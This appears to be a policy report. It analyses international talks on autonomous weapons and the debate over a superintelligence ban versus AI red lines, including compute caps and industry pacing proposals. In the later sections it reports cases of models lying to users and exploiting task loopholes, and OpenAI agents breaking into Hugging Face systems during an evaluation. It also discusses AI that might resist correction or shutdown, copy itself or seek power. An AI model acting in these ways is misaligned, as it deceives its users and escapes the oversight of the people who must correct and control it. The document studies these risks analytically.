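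Reports differ on where American allies stand. The Guardian lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. But Germany told heise online that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol if every member could accept it, and France had said in September that the new mandate could be a negotiating mandate. These governments would probably join a treaty that the United States accepted but are unlikely to push for one it rejects.

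The American delegation also said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons when they met that week. The discussion could lead to a joint statement like the one from Lima, but it does not commit either country to anything.

### Directive 3000.09 and the political declaration

The voluntary approach began in November 2012, when the Pentagon issued rules for itself in Directive 3000.09, which it updated in January 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before they are developed and again before they are deployed, but the directive doesn't ban any type. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as those that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision and don't target people. The deputy secretary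 of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The word "appropriate" is broad enough that a human could exercise judgment by choosing where and for how long a weapon will search for targets, without approving each attack.

In February 2023 the United States offered other countries similar principles in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of military AI, test it thoroughly and have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses. They should also be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

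The first version also contained the allies' promise to keep humans in control of actions critical to nuclear decisions. This was the declaration's most specific limit, and the version that other countries endorsed in November 2023 omitted it. Losing the limit as more countries joined is consistent with a trade-off between depth and participation, although the drafters may have had other reasons for removing it.

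### Fewer signatures at each power's convenience

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each of which produced a non-binding document. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives the number of endorsements:

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
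| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 | No | No |

The third figure is from late February 2026, and 85 countries had attended that summit. Neither the United States nor China seems to have explained its refusal in detail, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they did elsewhere.

For the United States, the best evidence is that it supported the General Assembly's broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed it in 2025. The text had not become much more demanding. Its main new step was three days of informal talks in Geneva, and it didn't restrict any weapon. But the American government had changed, and Trump regarded AI as a race to win. The Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored both resolutions, so a second American refusal was to be expected when their summit produced a document three months later. RSIS also mentions tension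 between the United States and Europe over Greenland and other issues.

China's absence needs another explanation, because China did not oppose the military AI resolution or abstain on it. In 2024 it refused the Seoul document, which contained a promise about human control over nuclear weapons. The 2026 document had no such promise, and China still stayed out, so that clause can't have been its only objection. China may prefer to discuss these rules at the United Nations, where it has more influence than at summits that American allies organise.

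Both powers refused to sign the document at the A Coruña summit, even though it was non-binding and banned no weapons. This counts against the view that major powers will accept a text if it is narrow or weak enough. A government also needs a reason to sign, such as a concession from a rival or the wish to look responsible, and in early 2026 neither power seems to have had one.

### Changes in weapons and on the battlefield

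Directive 3000.09 has probably changed more in practice than any of the international texts, because American officials have to follow its procedure when they develop a weapon. It is hard to judge how much the directive restrains them, since the reviews are mostly secret and the Pentagon has not announced that it rejected a weapon. Congress has required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029, which may eventually make the directive's effect easier to judge.

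The promise of legal reviews added little for many countries. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its members to check whether new weapons are lawful, and the United States, which never joined the protocol, conducts such reviews as a matter of policy.

There is no sign that the principles slowed procurement. In August 2023, six months after announcing the political declaration, the United States launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Many of these systems don't choose targets. Replicator also did not break any promise, because the declaration concerns how governments develop and use military AI.

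In Ukraine, electronic jamming has influenced the use of autonomy in weapons more than diplomacy has. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, often just before the drone reaches its target. Both armies have therefore used software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and guides the drone for the last stretch. A human still selects the target, so most definitions would not count this as a fully autonomous weapon. But a camera and software that can follow a tank can also search for one, and a software update might be enough to remove the pilot from the choice of target. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one, though manufacturers expect humans to keep deciding whether to strike.

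The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wrote in August 2026 that autonomous weapons were being deployed in Ukraine. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, is more cautious. It cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but not widely. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how much a human was involved in an attack. Even if humans still approve most strikes, that is weak evidence of a norm, because commanders have their own reasons to distrust software that might attack their troops.

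Both tracks also mostly fail to cover AI that helps people select targets, which is already in common use. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI to help find targets for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. Under the usual definition, a weapon is not autonomous if a person approves each target, even after a few seconds. The text of September 2026 does not address such target selection, according to the heise article. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could therefore enter into force without affecting the military AI that may have contributed to the most deaths so far.

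### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 a contract dispute tested how firmly the American government would commit to limits on autonomous weapons. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon's spokesman said that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but it would not let a supplier impose that limit. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued the government.

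This doesn't show that the Pentagon broke Directive 3000.09 or intended to. The directive allows autonomous weapons that pass the review, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than existing policy. But the Pentagon tried hard to avoid a binding promise about something it said it didn't want to do. Like the nuclear powers, it stated a rule but kept the right to change it. The nuclear powers said they were committed to human control over nuclear weapons but refused to support Resolution 80/23.

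The Pentagon can rewrite its directive without asking any other country. OpenAI published terms from its contract with the Pentagon that refer to the directive. The company said the rules in force when the agreement was made would still apply to its models even if the Pentagon later loosened its policy. If a court agreed, this contract would be harder for the government to get out of than the political declaration that 58 states endorsed.

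### Does the landmine model fit?

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, German political scientists, argue in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that the campaign copied its strategy from successful campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, which are too different from autonomous weapons. Soldiers can count and destroy landmines, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, so a ban on a category of weapon fits it poorly. Rosert and Sauer prefer a rule that requires human control over the use of force, whatever the weapon.

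Rosert and Sauer also think the campaign relied too much on the argument that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers. That argument worked against landmines because a simple mine will never be able to make the distinction. But software improves, and if a machine one day made fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier, the argument would support using the machine. The objection that a machine should not decide to kill a human being does not depend on the machine's accuracy. Landmines had also maimed thousands of people, and armies could fight without them. When Rosert and Sauer wrote, autonomous weapons had few known victims, and the major powers expected to gain a great deal from them.

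The campaign's positions since then respond to much of this objection. It no longer asks for a total ban, and it has made meaningful human control central to its demands. Campaigners can also point to blinding lasers, which states outlawed before any army depended on them. They doubt that weaker rules would be better. Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 that voluntary measures would "pave the way" for widespread use of autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* warns against an instrument that covers some autonomous weapons and leaves others unregulated, and says that states refused such a compromise on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. That comparison is not quite right for mines, because the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover antivehicle mines.

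Events since 2021 have mostly supported Rosert and Sauer on substance. The campaign moved towards the kind of rule they recommended, which is also where the expert group found agreement. Their warning about legal arguments also looks justified. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots complained that the talks had become so focused on compliance with international law that they risked neglecting human control, and that they did not address weapons that target people. The borrowed model did win over a large majority of governments, but as with landmines, that majority does not include the United States or Russia.

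### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a treaty don't have to wait for the expert group. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any member can propose a new protocol, and the UN must call a conference if a majority agrees. A majority is 65 members, and Stop Killer Robots counted 66 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. But some of them may not want to go against the major powers. Article 8 also says that such a conference adopts protocols in the same way as the original convention, which governments agreed on by consensus in 1980, so Russia could claim that it still had a veto.

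The other possibility is a separate treaty, like those on landmines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. Such a treaty could prohibit weapons that target people even if Russia did not consent. It might also influence the allies, suppliers and investors of states that do not join, as the landmine treaty did.

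However, countries outside a treaty would be harder to influence than they were with landmines. The United States stayed close to the landmine treaty's terms while it had little need for antipersonnel mines, but jamming is making autonomous weapons more useful every year. Violations would also be harder to prove than with mines, because investigators may be unable to tell from a wrecked drone whether a person or its software chose the target. And the countries on Russia's border are unlikely to join a treaty that bans weapons they might need.

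Leaving the CCW would also cause diplomatic problems. South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the work between several forums, and so did South Africa, which wants a treaty. A separate process would give the United States and Russia an excuse to disown the text they had just accepted.

For now, supporters of a treaty have more to gain by staying in the expert group's talks for the two years they have been given, because they can build on the text of September 2026 and a decision is due by the end of 2028. They should prepare a separate treaty in the meantime, since the United States and Russia have little reason to compromise if they believe the others will never leave. If the expert group then produces only another set of voluntary principles, or asks for more time, waiting longer would be hard to justify. A separate treaty would have the best chance if it covered only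 autonomous weapons that target people. Armies have less use for these than for weapons that attack missiles, radars or tanks, and the objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill is easy to understand.

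## Should frontier AI be limited by a ban on superintelligence or by narrower red lines?

Campaigners who want to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, worry mostly about systems that nobody has built, whereas armies already have some of the autonomous weapons that governments debate. Some campaigners want governments to ban the development of superintelligence. Others want red lines that prohibit specific capabilities, behaviours or uses of AI. The two proposals overlap, because some red lines would also forbid companies to build certain systems. The choice between them depends largely on whether the worst danger comes from using powerful AI or from building it, and much of the case for a ban rests on forecasts.

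### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and strong public support for going ahead. It doesn't propose inspections or a body to decide when these conditions are met.

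The signatories are politically diverse. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition.

One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denies that the prohibition is a ban "in the usual sense" and sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The prohibition could end, but it has no end date, and the public could refuse consent even after scientists had agreed.

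The institute also defines superintelligence in two ways. The statement defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, uses "most" cognitive tasks. A company could build a system that meets the second definition long before one that meets the first, so the choice of word could determine when the prohibition starts to restrict anyone.

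In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Seventy-three percent supported robust regulation, and 5 percent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the other 95 percent may include people with no opinion and people who would accept a race under rules. The AI Policy Institute's survey showed that support for a ban falls when voters can choose safety standards instead.

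### What a draft treaty would forbid

A prohibition needs much more detail than the statement provides. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to provide it, and borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further. The institute is an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years.

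Their agreement limits the computing power that developers may use to train a model, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is far below anything that could plausibly be called superintelligence. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the limit. People could keep using models like it, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

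Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring the specialised chips that AI training requires. Members would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones, using intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A rough calculation shows how strict this is. Assume that each chip completes 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so that sixteen complete 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Then:

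time to reach 10²² operations = 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

time to reach 10²⁴ operations ≈ two years

Someone with sixteen hidden chips would therefore need about two years to reach the prohibited level. But training methods also improve, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a hundredth of the computing power would be enough after just over four years. A week on sixteen hidden chips would then match the capability of a run that the agreement prohibits now.

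They therefore also want to restrict research. Members would ban work that makes general AI systems more capable or makes violations easier to hide, but would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few enough that governments could check compliance by interviewing them and protecting informants.

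A council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Countries outside it would face export controls on chips, and a country or company that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or a military attack. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

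Scher and colleagues, who make one of the most demanding proposals, admit that governments don't yet have the political will for it. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, which require little, and adding restrictions in stages.

### Red lines and a missed deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 around the opening of the UN General Assembly, asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer.

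The organisers, two non-profits called the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, don't endorse any particular lines, which they leave to scientists and diplomats. They do give ten examples, six about how people use AI and four about what AI systems do. Seven of them show how much the lines vary:

| Example | What it would forbid | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Use |
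| Mass surveillance | Using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | Use |
| Persuasion | Using AI that persuades better than human experts to manipulate large populations | Deployment and use |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that helps people develop such weapons | Deployment |
| Cyberattacks | Releasing uncontrolled AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Release |
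| Self-replication | AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation | Development and deployment |
| Termination | AI that people can't shut down at once if they lose control of it | Development |

The United States and China have agreed on only part of the nuclear red line, although the organisers say they have already agreed on it. The Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons and no other command decision.

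Some of these lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a March meeting in Beijing, encourages governments to enforce five red lines through domestic rules and international cooperation. AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without human approval and help, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or mislead their developers and regulators about whether they could cross a line. They also should not take actions that unduly increase their own power or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Most of these lines restrict what a system is able to do, even if it never does it.

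The organisers of the Global Call hoped that states would endorse a few red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and that a UN dialogue in Geneva would produce a fuller list in July. They then wanted the General Assembly to invite negotiations, or a group of ministers to launch them, by December. They report six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty. In early December 2026 there was no known agreement, nor even a known resolution or ministerial statement that would start negotiations on one. Governments are therefore almost certain to miss the deadline for an agreement.

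### Companies ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories at launch included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its co-founders. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories asked for the means to slow development later, but not for a slowdown now.

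This caution comes from competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, although any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He made three proposals, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China, so that a slowdown doesn't let Beijing overtake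 the United States. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing is needed and promised to admit evaluators too, but didn't endorse the whole plan.

Amodei put numbers on part of this in a second essay on 30 November. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying training its next model by at least six weeks. Critics who want a halt were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

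### What governments have accepted

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes promises about internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force, and its reported terms include no red lines or limits on development. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to another Associated Press report from the same day.

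In practice his government has been less permissive. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict some versions after officials decided that it was similarly capable. These measures limited who could use finished models, but the companies remained free to train better ones. They show that the US government will restrict AI models because of their capabilities, as long as it makes the decision itself.

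The United States has firmly rejected international control of AI. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of a 40-person scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. The American delegate registered a "strong objection" on grounds of sovereignty, according to a UN press release, even though the panel can only assess research and has no power to impose limits.

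At the Security Council in September, China's representative called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety, according to CNews, a Russian technology news site. He accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve a monopoly. China gives up little by calling for limits while the United States refuses them, and its current five-year plan aims to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development.

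In the most recent UN vote, on 24 November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development issues, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) and other Russian media give 42. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to Nakanune, another Russian news site. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

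Under the draft, the UN would bring countries together to discuss non-military AI and would support the scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue. The draft also opposes a monopoly on AI by a few countries and companies, according to Sputnik, which is owned by the Russian state. It would not ban any system or use. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the European Union complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks there had begun. Many of the same governments had supported the panel in February. The vote is therefore better evidence of distrust of Russia and disagreements over procedure than of which governments would accept limits on AI.

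### Why a rule on use might come too late

A norm on use can work for nuclear weapons because building a warhead and using it are separate acts. A stored warhead doesn't launch itself, so a government can own thousands and still obey the norm. Supporters of a ban expect superintelligence to be different, for reasons that Scher and colleagues set out.

Engineers create a modern AI model through an automated training process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than by writing its goals into code. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to predict how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations. A model far more capable than its makers might therefore pursue goals they never chose, and might be able to stop them from correcting it. This could happen during testing in the company's own data centre, before any customer or army had used the model, so a rule about what people may do with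 the model would not prevent it.

This argument applies to some risks more than others. If a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen, the harm depends on how a person uses the model, and the company can reduce it by controlling access. But building the model still creates a risk, because a thief who copies it can ignore the company's rules.

Rules on testing and deployment may be enough to prevent loss of control if developers can contain a dangerous model long enough to study and correct it. Amodei thinks companies can build AI safely, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers could count on controlling even the early human-level systems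 that might help with alignment research.

### A development ban under another name?

The Global Call's red line on self-replication targets a dangerous ability without mentioning superintelligence, but its wording can be read in two ways. On one reading, it covers every model that could, given enough computers, copy itself and design a better successor, so companies may not build such models at all. As AI becomes better at programming, this rule would come to forbid most new frontier models, much as a ban would.

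A red line that covers only models acting without permission would let a company build a model, keep it in a secure data centre and tell it to design its successor, since the company would have authorised every step. But this kind of automated AI research worries many supporters of a ban, because each generation could build the next one faster than people can check it. So the red line either bans development or leaves much of the gap open.

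A rule on automated AI research differs from other rules on use, because using a model to build its successor is also a way of developing AI. Anthropic's 14-day wait is formally a rule on use, since it doesn't restrict what the company may train. How much such a wait affects development depends on its length. If a company trained a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would cover about 12 percent of that time, and a 90-day wait 75 percent. Development would slow by less than these figures suggest, because researchers could keep working with older models. Even a permanent rule wouldn't ban AI development, because people could still build more capable systems themselves. It would target the route to superintelligence that people fear would be fastest, but a company would have to show how its own staff use its models.

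Red lines based on capabilities also need a test, and a developer can test a model only after training at least part of it. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which developers pause if a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause, which amounts to a ban on development that begins when a model fails.

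A test can detect a forbidden ability too late. Suppose a developer tests a model each time the computing power used to train it doubles, and the ability appears at 1.1 units. The model passes at 1 unit and is not tested again until 2 units, when training has gone almost twice as far as it should have. More frequent tests would help, as would stopping well short of the red line, but the second option is useful only if the developer has some idea where the line is.

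Inspectors can check compliance with a limit on computing power before training starts, which avoids this problem. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so the limit would forbid harmless large models and allow small ones that better methods had made dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute's prohibition has no such limit, so somebody would still need to test whether a system counted as superintelligent. In that respect, the prohibition is a red line set at a very high level of capability. The clearest difference is that the treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids large training runs until researchers know how to make them safe, while most red lines allow them until a test reveals a danger.

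### Evidence and forecasts

There is good evidence that developers don't fully control their models. Scher and colleagues cite models that lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. These cases show that training can produce behaviour that developers did not want, but not that a superintelligence would try to take power or that it would succeed.

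Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can't be checked against any comparable past event. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Both figures are informed opinion, although Amodei runs a company that profits from powerful AI. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance would be enough to justify a halt. That is reasonable if the figure is roughly right and a halt would remove most of the risk, but both are uncertain.

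Predictions about timing are just as uncertain. The Global Call cites forecasters whose median date for AI that can spread across the internet on its own was 2027. Amodei warned in September 2026 that sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers within six to twelve months, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both predictions can soon be checked against events, but no country has tried anything like the draft treaty, so the claim that it would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence can't be checked this way.

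### Objections to a ban

Governments could probably verify a ban on large training runs in the near future, although critics say that nobody could. A frontier model needs thousands of expensive chips, which come from a few suppliers and use a great deal of electricity. That makes training easier to monitor than the software in a nuclear command system. But inspectors would need lasting physical access to data centres, and Scher and colleagues concede that remote methods are at an early stage. They also acknowledge that some newer models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer questions, so a limit on training captures less of what matters. The case that a ban can be verified therefore gets weaker each year that governments wait.

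A ban is another weakest-link problem, because a single cheat would gain a large advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. They propose searching for existing chips as well as tracking new ones, because each government would otherwise assume that the other was hiding some. They admit that a leader who suspected a secret project might still abandon the agreement.

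The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a major power can hide a large violation for years. Forbidden AI training may be easier to detect because it needs chips that other countries can trace, but leaders would also be more tempted to cheat if they believed that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Lifland accepts that danger but would still pause immediately to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China clearly intended to race anyway, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid falling behind. This plan is a reasonable answer to the charge that a pause is naive, but it relies on American officials judging China's intentions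 correctly while a lead of perhaps a few months disappears.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Governments would know where every large group of chips was, approve medium-sized training runs and question researchers about their work. The United States and China would initially control the council. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. They would limit abuse by keeping the powers narrow and their use transparent. But the surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty did, to prevent a concentration of power that is still only a prediction.

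### Objections to red lines

Red lines are less precise in practice than they sound. Two people can disagree about what counts as "significantly improving" a model or as "meaningful human control", and the Global Call's organisers leave the definitions to later negotiations. They argue, however, that AI companies have already begun to write usable thresholds. They cite OpenAI's safety framework, which requires the company to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyberattack capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

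OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra on 1 September as the company's first model to reach that threshold, the critical level. OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The company had paused internal work that didn't meet stronger controls, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so the threshold did change its conduct. But OpenAI wrote the rule and decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. Companies can also change such rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

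An AI system can also cross a red line before its developer knows. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. The week's delay was tolerable, but it might not have been if the agents had been able to copy themselves to other computers and keep running there.

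Supporters of red lines could partly solve the problem of companies testing themselves by placing outside evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei proposes. With employee-level access, evaluators could check how a company trains its models, test the finished product, and report incidents that the company would prefer to keep quiet. They might still miss an ability that a model doesn't reveal in tests. And in the plan Amodei outlined in September, evaluators would only verify and report, so a government would still have to decide who can order a company to stop.
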